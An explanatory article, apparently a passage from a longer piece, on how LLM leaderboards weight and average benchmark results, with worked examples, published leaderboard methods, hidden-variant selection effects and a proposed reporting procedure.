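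The changes of leader on Turk's clinical benchmark and SWE-bench are both unresolved. On Turk's benchmark, GPT-5's lead under equal weights is a tenth of its standard error. EmbeddingGemma 2 and its predecessor are less than half a point apart under both averages, so if a gap must be at least 2 points to count, their reversal is unresolved no matter how narrow the intervals are. Someone who cares about gaps of less than half a point would need the paired intervals to decide.

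## Which average fits which purpose?

If two averages rank different models first even after allowing for noise, the choice between them depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a model for particular work should weight the tests by their relevance to that work. For a broad comparison with no particular user in mind, weighting tasks equally is usually a better default than weighting datasets equally, but only if the tasks are sensibly divided. Pooling all the questions makes sense mainly when they are a sample of real requests.

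| Purpose | Weights that suit it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting success on requests like those in the pool | Every question equal | The pool may not resemble the reader's own requests |
| Summarising a suite whose datasets all test different things | Every dataset equal | Popular research topics count several times |
| Comparing models across many kinds of work | Every task equal | The result depends on how the maintainer divides the tasks |
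| Choosing a model for known work | Shares of that work, adjusted for the cost of mistakes | Reliable shares are hard to obtain |
| Avoiding serious failures | All weight on the worst task | The result depends on one task, often just the hardest |

### Pooling every question

If a company tests several models on 1,000 requests drawn at random from its own records, the question-level average estimates the share of future requests that each model will handle well. Common types of request appear more often in the sample, so they rightly count for more.

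Most suites are not drawn this way, and the sizes of their datasets often reflect how easy the questions were to collect. BenchHub, the collection of benchmarks behind *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, has 77,120 questions from ToolBench, which tests the use of software tools, and only 164 from the coding test HumanEval. A question-level average would give ToolBench 470 times the weight of HumanEval for reasons unrelated to their importance.

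Even a pool of real requests depends on who made them. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people type a prompt, see responses from two models and vote for the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were only greetings, and users still picked a winner for 79% of them. A question about how many r's are in "strawberry" came up 205 times. A travel company would learn little from such prompts. LMArena could remove them, but its staff would then be choosing the mix rather than simply sampling what visitors typed.

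### Counting every dataset once

The dataset-level average uses every result and doesn't require anyone to group the datasets. It works well if each dataset tests something different. Otherwise, the tasks that researchers test most often count several times.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 questions, with the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It found that the benchmarks centre on programming, while most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. An average that gives each of these benchmarks equal weight would also emphasise programming.

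Datasets with different names can also measure much the same thing. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, estimates how many independent things a suite of $k$ benchmarks measures:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between benchmarks. Each one measures how much of the variation in scores lies along one independent direction. Four unrelated benchmarks would give a value of 4. If three of them were perfectly correlated and the fourth unrelated, the eigenvalues would be 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the value would be 16/10, or 1.6. For 12 well-known benchmarks, the value was 4.8 among the stronger half of 295 models.

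Wang also split the 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times. The two sets had different leaders in 92% of the trials. The top two models were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart overall, so a small shift in scores could change the leader.

A maintainer can limit this kind of repetition by giving near-duplicate datasets the combined weight of one dataset, or by keeping only one of them, as Gjorgjevikj and colleagues did. But a high correlation doesn't prove that two datasets test the same skill. Scores in mathematics and law may rise together because larger models do better at both, and a law firm would still want law to count in full.

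The size of the discount also depends on which models are in the table. When Wang included the weaker half of the models, the value for the same 12 benchmarks fell from 4.8 to 2.1, because the difference between strong and weak models outweighed all others. Adding weak models would therefore make the same benchmarks look more redundant.

When two benchmarks contain the same question, removing one copy is better than adjusting the weights. BenchHub's English collection contains 285 pairs of nearly identical questions from different benchmarks, and almost all are word-for-word matches. These pairs are a tiny part of the collection, but about 100 of them match a question in MMLU with one in SeaEval, which supplies only 275 questions. Giving SeaEval and MMLU equal weight would count these questions twice and give the SeaEval copy far more weight than the MMLU copy.

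### Counting every task once

Weighting tasks equally stops popular research topics from dominating the score, but how the tasks are divided can change which model ranks first. Suppose a suite has one dataset each for writing prose, writing new code and fixing bugs. Programming counts for half the score if the maintainer treats the two programming datasets as one task, and two-thirds if the maintainer treats them as two.

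| Model | Prose | New code | Bug fixing | Average with programming as one task | Average with programming as two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 62 | 58 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| B | 70 | 69 | 67 | 69.0 | 68.7 |

Splitting programming into two tasks moves the lead from model A to model B, even though their answers stay the same. The split lowers the weight of prose from 50% to 33%, and A leads only when that weight is above 44%.

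This also happens with real models. BenchHub sorts its questions into six subjects, and *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports these English scores for two versions of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Subject | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Art and sports | 66.2 | 61.0 |
| Culture | 69.8 | 64.7 |
| Humanities and social science | 72.3 | 69.8 |
| Social intelligence | 57.7 | 53.2 |
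| Science | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Technology | 75.1 | 84.7 |
| Average of the six subjects | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| Average of two groups (science and technology, everything else) | 72.4 | 73.0 |

Qwen3-Next leads if all six subjects count equally, but Qwen3-30B leads if science and technology are grouped as one task and the other four subjects as another, because this grouping raises the combined weight of science and technology from a third to a half.

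Most of Qwen3-30B's advantage in technology comes from one of its 16 topics, artificial intelligence, where it scores 87.5 and Qwen3-Next scores 51.8. On the other 15 topics, the two models' plain averages are less than half a point apart. If the models had tied on technology, Qwen3-Next would lead under both divisions. The gap on artificial intelligence is large enough that the questions themselves should be checked before anyone treats it as a difference in ability.

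A maintainer can make the division less arbitrary by adopting an existing one. BenchHub based its subjects partly on the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books. This stops a maintainer from choosing a division to suit a favoured model, but the Dewey categories were not designed as weights, so they give no reason to count art and sports as much as all of science.

Another safeguard is to repeat the analysis with the prompts grouped differently. Jung and colleagues used software to sort LMArena's prompts into 400 small clusters and then into 53 broader categories. They then repeated this with between 100 and 600 clusters, checking which prompts fell into the categories whose rankings differed most or least from the overall ranking. The repeated runs agreed on 86% of prompts.

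Giving full weight to each task with little test data makes the average noisier. Merging these tasks reduces that noise, but it changes the weights again. The dataset-level average also weights tasks, and nobody chose those weights deliberately, so it isn't a neutral alternative.

### Judging a model by its worst task

For some purposes, any average is the wrong summary. A public agency that serves people in many languages may prefer a model that is adequate in every language over a model that is excellent in most but fails in one. It could rank models by their lowest score in any language, so that high scores in other languages cannot make up for a failure.

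Ranking models by their lowest score across BenchHub's six subjects would leave Qwen3-Next in first place, with 57.7. Llama 3 70B would rise from fifth by the plain average to second, with 54.1.

A model's lowest score partly reflects which subject is hardest. Social intelligence is the lowest-scoring subject for 10 of the 15 models in the study, and art and sports is the lowest for the other five, so the ranking by worst subject depends only on those two subjects.

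Another option is to rank models by their largest shortfall, which is the most points they fall behind the best model on any task. Qwen3-30B then ranks first, because it is never more than 5.2 points behind, while Qwen3-Next is 9.6 points behind on technology. Ranking by lowest score suits someone who needs a minimum standard on every task, while ranking by largest shortfall suits someone who wants to avoid regretting their choice of model. Both measures depend on a single result per model, so a few faulty questions can decide the order.

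### Weights taken from use

An average weighted by use is the most practical, because it estimates how well a model will do on the work it will be given. Each task's weight is its share of that work, and those shares are hard to find.

Benchmark designers define useful work differently. OpenAI's GDPval, as described in *UpBench* (2025), takes its tasks from 44 occupations in sectors that contribute heavily to national income. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses complete projects from online freelance markets. *JobBench* (2026) tests the work that experts most want to delegate. It objects to choosing work by economic value, an approach it associates with replacing people. The model that is best at the work employers pay most for may not be best at the work experts want to delegate.

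The most frequent requests also may not be the most important. Suppose 90% of a firm's requests are routine messages and 10% are contracts, and a mistake in a contract costs 20 times as much. Model A scores 95 on messages and 70 on contracts, and model B scores 90 and 80. Weighting by the number of requests puts A ahead, 92.5 to 89.0. Weighting by the cost of mistakes gives contracts 69% of the weight and puts B ahead, 83.1 to 77.8. Huang treats a score that trades success against costs or delays as a different estimand from the success rate, so the two rankings don't contradict each other.

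Records of past use also understate the work that a better model could take on, because people stop asking for things that earlier models did badly. A buyer who expects to use a new model differently has to estimate the future mix of tasks.

Once a buyer has the shares, they can often reuse existing tests. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* maps public benchmark scores to work activities, and those activities to areas of a financial business. This takes much less work than writing new tests, but it depends on public benchmarks predicting performance on the firm's own version of each activity.

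### BenchHub and the legal chatbot

BenchHub lets users build a test with their own mix of questions. It combines 54 benchmarks, with about 839,000 questions in 10 languages. Software labels each question by attributes such as its subject, the skill it requires and whether it concerns a particular culture.

These labels are useful because a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that 65% of the English questions fall outside their benchmarks' stated subjects. Some of that 65% is labelling error, since the software assigns the right subject only about 87% of the time.

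The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 32,954 English and 21,541 Korean questions. The 29.5% of model pairs mentioned earlier, which change order between the science questions and the art and sports questions, come from the English results. In those results, the typical model's best and worst ranks across the six subjects are five places apart. Among pairs whose overall scores differ by 5 points or less, the median overall gap is 1.2 points, but when each pair's gaps are averaged across subjects, the median is 4.7 points.

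To see how much the mix of subjects matters, the researchers ran 100 simulations, drawing 1,000-question tests in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, and in the subject proportions of two other benchmarks, MixEval and Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name). On average, a model's accuracy varied across the four mixes by 3.4 points in English and about 5 points in Korean. The difference between a model's ranks under two mixes was statistically significant in more than half of cases. But with so many repeated draws, even a small shift in ranks can be significant, and it may not change which model ranks first.

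The leader changes most clearly under a profile for a legal chatbot, which gives equal weight to three sets of English questions: those about law, those that require reasoning and those that call for a free-form response. Qwen3-30B ranks first on this profile, while Qwen3-Next ranks first on a general mix stratified by subject.

Qwen3-30B wins because of its advantage in reasoning, where it leads Qwen3-Next by 74.4 to 68.2. On the law questions alone, it scores 63.8, behind Qwen3-Next at 66.8 and Llama 3 70B at 67.7. Law is guaranteed only a third of the weight, because the reasoning and free-form questions can be about any subject. A law firm might prefer to test only legal questions that require reasoning, which could lead it to a different decision.

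The paper has four other profiles. Qwen3-32B comes first for a counselling service in Korea, a profile that puts half the weight on psychology. Qwen3-Next comes first for a guide to traditional Korean art, a mathematics tutor for Korean students, and a test of science and technology. The last result is hard to explain from the subject scores, because Qwen3-30B is ahead in both science and technology. The profile probably uses a different mix of topics within those subjects.

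None of the 15 models is a frontier model, and the largest has 80 billion parameters. The study shows that changing the mix can change which model a user should pick, but the effect may be larger or smaller among the strongest models.

### Letting users set the weights

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight categories of LMArena prompts and see how the ranking changes. The model minimax-m1 ranks 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. None of the eight Claude models in the data is in the overall top 20, but three are in the top five for data processing and analysis. In other categories, such as home maintenance, the ranking is almost the same as the overall one.

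Ten people with experience of AI or related work tried the tool. Several removed subcategories that didn't suit their needs, such as advanced topics in a test for school mathematics. One participant saw a model with a 100% win rate in mathematics education but ignored it because the sample was small. Another added related categories to get more evidence. The study is too small to show whether the tool leads to better choices, but some participants did consider sample size as well as rank.

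User-set weights have risks too. Jung and colleagues warn that users may have narrow goals, incomplete knowledge or the biases of their organisation. Someone who can see the ranking while setting the weights can also adjust them until a favourite model comes first. Setting the weights before seeing the results would prevent this, but it would also prevent users from learning as they explore.

Changing the weights also can't make an unsuitable measure suitable. On LMArena's mathematics prompts, when one response was correct and the other was wrong, voters chose the correct one only 74% of the time. A user who doubles the weight of mathematics therefore gives more influence to votes that depend partly on style.

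### Should anyone publish a single ranking?

Some researchers conclude that no single ranking can serve everyone. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues for small portfolios of rankings instead. Its method compares each user's vote with 389 rankings and estimates how likely each ranking is to reflect that user's preferences. *LivingArena* (2026), in which models question one another, argues that a single number should not replace separate scores for asking and answering.

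In *LivingArena*'s results, GPT-5.5 ranks first under all five weightings tested, which range from asking questions alone to answering them alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview ranks second on answering alone but fifth under the other four weightings. A buyer therefore needs to decide how to weight the two skills only when choosing among models other than GPT-5.5.

Despite the case against rankings, people still have to make decisions. A buyer cannot try every model and needs a shortlist. A developer with two versions of a model has to choose which to release. A policymaker deciding which models need closer examination cannot consult every user's preferences. If a leaderboard doesn't combine its results, these readers will combine them in their own way, perhaps by counting how often each model comes first.

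A single ranking is reasonable if its readers share a purpose or if the same model leads under every plausible set of weights. Otherwise, separate rankings for a few specific purposes would serve readers better. One participant in Jung and colleagues' study described how a team in a company might agree on its priorities and then use the resulting ranking to explain its choice.

### How the choice of score affects the variety of models

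Developers respond to leaderboard scores, so a scoring rule can influence which models exist as well as how they rank. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) argue that win rates can push developers towards similar all-round models when users would benefit more from specialists.

In one of their examples, an existing model is worth 5 points to users on each of two tasks. A developer can build a rival worth 12 points in total, divided between the tasks in any way. Users choose a model separately for each task and sometimes choose the worse one. If the rival is worth $v$ points on a task, the probability that a user picks it is

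$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v - 5)}}$$

| Rival's value on the two tasks | Average win rate | Total value users receive |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 17.0 |

Win rate counts a one-point win the same as a seven-point win. The developer therefore gets a higher win rate from a model that is slightly better at both tasks, but users gain far more from a specialist that they can combine with the existing model.

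Win rates can favour specialists over all-rounders. If the rival has only 8 points, its win rate is 27% when it divides them equally between the tasks and 48% when it puts them all into one. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a newcomer has to be strong enough before spreading its value becomes the best strategy.

They propose multiplying the probability of a win by the value of the winning response. In the example, the specialist then scores 12.0 over the two tasks and the all-rounder 8.8. This method requires users to rate how good a response is, which they do less reliably than picking the better of two. The argument also depends on users being able to switch models between tasks. Someone who wants one model for everything would be badly served by one that is useless at half the work. They accept that specialisation may be undesirable if users can consider only a few models.

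*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about platforms that choose which model to offer. In its example, two platforms offer different models until a third becomes available that performs well for every type of user. Both platforms switch to it, and average user welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84 because the new model serves minority users less well than the specialist model it replaced.

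Evidence from real leaderboards is more reassuring. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) shows in theory that developers who are good at different things can keep different strengths even when the same weights apply to everyone. It also examines LMArena's ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% from July 2024 to September 2026, but developers did not all converge on the same profile. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 showed the same relative strength or weakness in every quarter.

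Developers improved most where they were behind. For every 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next model gained about 4.8 more points there. This fits the paper's theory that improving in a category is more valuable to developers when that category has more weight. But leaderboards may not have caused the pattern, since customer complaints could also push developers to fix weak areas.

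## What should a leaderboard publish?

A leaderboard should publish enough for readers to see which average it uses and to calculate a different one. It should therefore give the purpose of the score, the weights, every model's result on every dataset and the uncertainty in the ranking. Leaderboards in use in late 2026 publish much of this, though in different forms.

### How current leaderboards combine results

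*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, explains how the company calculates its Intelligence Index. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the formulas for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a general test that replaces about a sixth of its questions at each update, so that models are less likely to have trained on them. HAKARI-Bench ranks models that search for documents. The table compares these four leaderboards with MTEB.

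| Leaderboard | What decides the order | How results reach a common scale | What readers can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Weighted mean of nine evaluations in four categories | Mostly percentages, plus one converted rating | Weights, question counts and category scores |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Ability estimate, with no fixed weights | A fitted curve for each benchmark | Code, and scores with 90% intervals |
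| LiveBench | Task-level average of 18 datasets in six tasks | Every mark runs from 0 to 1 | Questions, code and models' answers |
| MTEB | Borda count, with two averages alongside | Ranks | Scores by dataset |
| HAKARI-Bench | Borda count, or one of two averages if the user prefers | Ranks, for the Borda count | The table as a spreadsheet file |

Artificial Analysis gives each category 25% of its index but divides that share unevenly within the category. The next table compares its weights for version 5.0.1, released in November 2026, with the weights that pooling every question would produce.

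| Category | Evaluation | Questions | Published weight | Weight if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | 15% | 1.8% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (jobs across business apps) | 657 | 5% | 12.7% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | 5% | 1.9% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 132 | 15% | 2.6% |
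| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 | 10% | 1.3% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific command-line work) | 70 | 15% | 1.4% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (physics problems) | 40 | 10% | 0.8% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (recalling facts without inventing them) | 3,000 | 15% | 58.2% |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 10% | 19.4% |

The four evaluations with fewer than 100 questions contain 5% of the questions but have half the weight. One CritPt problem counts about 50 times as much as one AA-Omniscience question. There are good reasons to weight long projects heavily, but the ranking then depends on a small sample of them. Artificial Analysis runs CritPt five times per model, which reduces the effect of variation in a model's answers but not the effect of which 40 problems happen to be on the test.

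AA-Briefcase also needs rescaling, because its main result is an Elo rating, which rises when a model beats strong rivals in head-to-head comparisons. The company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A 100-point lead in the rating therefore adds 5 points on the evaluation and 0.75 points on the whole index. The index keeps the rating a model had when it was added, so models added later don't change its score.

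Epoch AI's index has no table of weights to publish because it applies item response theory, described earlier, to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks. A benchmark reveals most about models close to its difficulty, so strong and weak models are effectively scored on different mixes of tasks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how scores depend on this mix by recalculating them from benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering.

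LiveBench applies the two-step rule, though it calls datasets "tasks" and tasks "categories". Coding has two datasets and instruction-following has four, so each coding dataset gets 8.3% of the total weight and each instruction-following dataset gets 4.2%.

HELM's Capabilities leaderboard ranks models by mean score. For an Arabic leaderboard, Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, used at most 1,000 random questions from each subset of a test to make the subsets closer in size. A cap like this makes the weights in a question-level average more even but not equal, because a subset with 5,000 questions shrinks to 1,000 while one with 200 stays at 200. The retired Open LLM Leaderboard avoided weighting by size by taking a plain mean of its benchmarks' scores.

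Leaderboards also differ in how they handle missing results. HAKARI-Bench ranks only models that have completed every dataset in the user's selection. Epoch AI accepts incomplete records, but a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Artificial Analysis retries a failed question up to 30 times and withholds results if persistent failures have distorted them. If a company's own software blocks a question everywhere, the model may get no credit for it, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect too small to matter.

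*Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a public repository of results that the MTEB leaderboard uses, and SBERT's *Evaluation with MTEB* shows how to download them with a few lines of code. Anyone who dislikes the Borda count can therefore rank the models another way without running any of them.

### Misleading readers with correct figures

In the three-model example, the developers of A, B and C could each announce first place, with correct scores of 81.4, 73.75 and 72.5. Each would only have to choose an average after seeing the results and not mention the other two averages. Developers can choose datasets and model versions in the same way.

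Stating which average a leaderboard uses lets readers judge its effect. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) compared an Italian company's model with 15 others and reported that they combined results by dataset. They sorted their nine datasets into seven tasks. Mathematics is one of the tasks and has three of the datasets, so it would have 33% of the weight in a plain mean of the datasets but 14% in an average of the seven tasks.

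The choice of average matters for EngGPT2, which beats Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B on two competition mathematics datasets but trails all three models on the datasets for Italian language, tool use and long documents. Weighting tasks equally, instead of datasets, lowers the combined weight of the two mathematics datasets from 22% to 10% and raises that of the three datasets on which EngGPT2 trails from 33% to 43%. Readers can calculate these weights because Sassella and colleagues name both their averaging rule and their datasets.

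Choosing the datasets gives a developer more freedom than choosing the average. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one announcement. Even the most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements analysed. An average over one developer's chosen benchmarks usually can't be compared with an average over another's.

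Developers also describe the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 54% of the announcements that included it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, agents or "cost-efficient intelligence". These labels would change a task-level average, because moving a dataset from coding to reasoning changes the weight of every dataset in both groups.

The study covers public announcements and leaves out technical documents, where developers may report more. It also can't show why a developer left a benchmark out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the strongest models have nearly mastered some older tests, which is an innocent reason to omit them. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500 (a set of competition problems), the tests on which Indian models do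 best. The paper adds that developers may omit a test because of its cost or to improve their position.

A developer can even use different models for different tests, in which case the average score doesn't belong to any single model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that this happened with Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in 2025, and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

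### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

The winner's curse also inflates a score when a developer publishes the best of many private versions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and published the best. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1 point. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring variant will score about 2 points too high on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the excess falls to about 1.3 points, because chance tends to raise or lower all the variants' scores on the same questions.

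Because outsiders know neither the number of variants nor the correlation, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive under different assumptions about the correlation. They apply this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the results of 395 models on 28,659 questions to examine 394 claims that a model was better than the next model below it from another developer.

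Of the 394 claims, 391 failed an ordinary significance test even before accounting for hidden variants, and the median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. The first-place model's lead passed, at 2.61 standard errors. With eight hidden variants, that lead could remain significant after all of Yang and Chen's corrections if the correlation between variants was at least 0.56. With 27, the correlation would have to be at least 0.85.

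The audit doesn't show that any developer on this leaderboard hid anything. Meta submitted its 27 variants to LMArena instead, and Yang and Chen use the number only as a reference point. Neighbouring models are also the hardest to separate, so the audit provides little evidence about models further apart.

A developer who tries many versions of a model has more chances of a lucky result when the average gives a small dataset a large weight. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and the mathematics test GSM8K, which has 1,319. When the two datasets count equally, GSM8K accounts for about 91% of the sampling variance, although it has only 9% of the questions. The typical correlation between two versions is 0.89 across the pooled questions but 0.46 for the equal-weight score.

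That result assumes the questions are independent. When the researchers treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its questions, as the sample, the correlation for the equal-weight score rose to 0.92, since luck with a whole subject affects all five versions alike.

### A reporting procedure

The following steps apply to a leaderboard's maintainer, and most of them also suit a developer who is announcing a model.

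1. State what the score is for. A purpose gives readers grounds for accepting or rejecting the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* takes this approach for single professions, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in a profession's work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to long office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. The cost is a smaller audience for each ranking, so a general leaderboard may need several.

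2. Fix the tasks, datasets and weights before testing any model. Nobody can then adjust them to suit a favourite. The cost is that fixed choices go out of date as models master old tests. Artificial Analysis released nine versions of its index in 2026 and changed the weights in at least four. It lists the changes under version numbers, which helps readers avoid comparing scores from different versions. A maintainer could also rank the same results with the old and new weights once at each change, to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of new models. Yang and Chen would have maintainers ask developers how many variants they tested, with a record showing that they settled on those variants before seeing results. A number alone doesn't prove that they did.

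3. Publish every model's score on every dataset, with the number of questions. Readers can then apply their own weights. The table should mark missing results as missing and give the reason, and it should list the exact version of each model and the settings used. Epoch AI notes that testers often leave out the prompt and the temperature, a setting for how much a model's answers vary, which makes it hard to explain why two published scores differ. The table should also name any developer that paid for a dataset. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and according to *The Benchmark Trap*, it and Epoch AI agreed to keep this secret until OpenAI announced a model that did well on it. Full publication takes staff time and risks leaking questions into training data. LiveBench limits that risk by holding back new questions for a month. A maintainer can also publish marks under question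 numbers without the text, which is enough for paired comparisons.

4. Show both the dataset-level and the task-level average. If they agree on the order, readers can stop worrying about how many datasets each task has. If they disagree, readers know to look at the tasks. This adds a column and an opportunity for developers to quote whichever average favours them, so the maintainer should name the main one in advance.

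5. Give an interval for each score and for the gaps between leading models, and say what the interval covers. LiveBench reports 95% intervals, the Epoch Capabilities Index 90% intervals, and Epoch AI's charts of single benchmarks one standard error either way, which covers only about 68%. The same uncertainty would look almost twice as large in LiveBench's format as in those charts. Intervals can be expensive, because measuring the variation in a model's answers means running the test repeatedly. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on the science test GPQA Diamond.

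6. Say how far the weights must move to change the leader. A buyer can compare this with their own work more easily than they can interpret a covariance. It is best put as a sentence, such as "B overtakes A if legal work counts for more than 31%." The calculation costs almost nothing once the table exists, but some readers may mistake a large distance for statistical certainty.

7. Show ties as ties. Numbering models 1, 2 and 3 implies differences that the data often can't support, as Yang and Chen's audit found. The cost is a less exciting table, along with a technical difficulty. A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C. Giving each model a range of plausible places, such as "1 to 2", handles this better than forcing models into groups.

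### A specimen report

Suppose a maintainer tests three invented models for a company that writes software for law firms.

| | Questions | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, dataset 1 | 400 | 78 | 74 | 66 |
| Coding, dataset 2 | 400 | 71 | 68 | 60 |
| Coding, dataset 3 | 400 | 64 | 59 | 55 |
| Legal questions | 300 | 62 | 71 | 58 |
| Dataset-level average | | 68.8 | 68.0 | 59.8 |
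| Task-level average | | 66.5 | 69.0 | 59.2 |
| Plausible places | | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 3 |

A fair report could read:

> Alder and Birch share first place on these four datasets, and Cedar is at least 7 points behind both. Alder scores 0.8 points more than Birch if every dataset counts equally (95% interval −1.6 to 3.1), and Birch scores 2.5 points more if coding and legal work count equally (−0.5 to 5.5). Alder is better at coding and Birch at legal questions, so Alder scores higher only if coding makes up more than 69% of the score.

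A misleading one could read:

> Alder is the best model for legal software, scoring 69.2% on a test of 1,500 questions.

The 69.2% figure is correct. It is the question-level average, which gives legal questions 20% of the weight and shows Alder's largest lead, 1.4 points. The misleading version omits that lead's interval, which also includes zero, and Alder's 9-point deficit on legal questions. Birch's developer could mislead readers just as easily by quoting only the task-level average.

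The two models tie overall, but Alder leads by 4.0 points on coding (1.4 to 6.6) and Birch leads by 9.0 on legal questions (3.7 to 14.3). These intervals assume that the questions are independent and that the models' marks have a correlation of 0.5, and they apply only to these four datasets.

Adding more legal questions would be the best way to break the tie under equal task weights. If Birch kept its 9-point lead on another 900 legal questions, the interval for its task-level lead would be 0.6 to 4.4 points.

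### What readers can check for themselves

Many announcements give only a headline average, but readers can often find category scores elsewhere and use them to check whether the average follows its stated rule. Raschka's public gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on Artificial Analysis's index, with category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. The plain mean of those four scores is 26.05, which is consistent with equal weights. A small mismatch wouldn't prove an error, because the official total uses the AA-Briefcase rating from the day the model was added, and the published rating can change later.

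With category scores and the number of datasets in each category, a reader can also calculate the average that the leaderboard left out. The table gives that average for some of the LiveBench results that White and colleagues published.

| Model | Task-level average (published) | Dataset-level average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 58.5 | 58.6 |
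| o1-mini | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| Gemini-exp-1121 | 56.0 | 57.7 |

The leader's margin grows from 6.2 points to 7.4. Further down the ranking, o1-mini's 0.7-point lead over Gemini-exp-1121 disappears, leaving a difference smaller than the rounding error in the category scores. This happens because Gemini is nearly 15 points better at instruction-following, the category with the most datasets.

If a leaderboard doesn't publish category scores, a reader can still compare the lead with the likely noise. For two models near 65% on 1,000 questions, the rule of thumb from earlier gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for the gap, so a lead of less than 3 points is weak evidence that the leading model is better. Unequal question weights usually make the uncertainty larger.

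Readers can make some useful checks without arithmetic. They can compare the benchmarks in an announcement with those the same developer used for its previous model, and ask about any that are missing. They can also check that both models have results on the same datasets, that both scores come from the same version of the index, and that the model tested is the one on sale.

Readers can't tell from a published average how many variants a developer tried in private. A buyer can get around this by testing the released model on fresh questions from their own work, because any luck that helped a variant win on the public test should not carry over to new questions.
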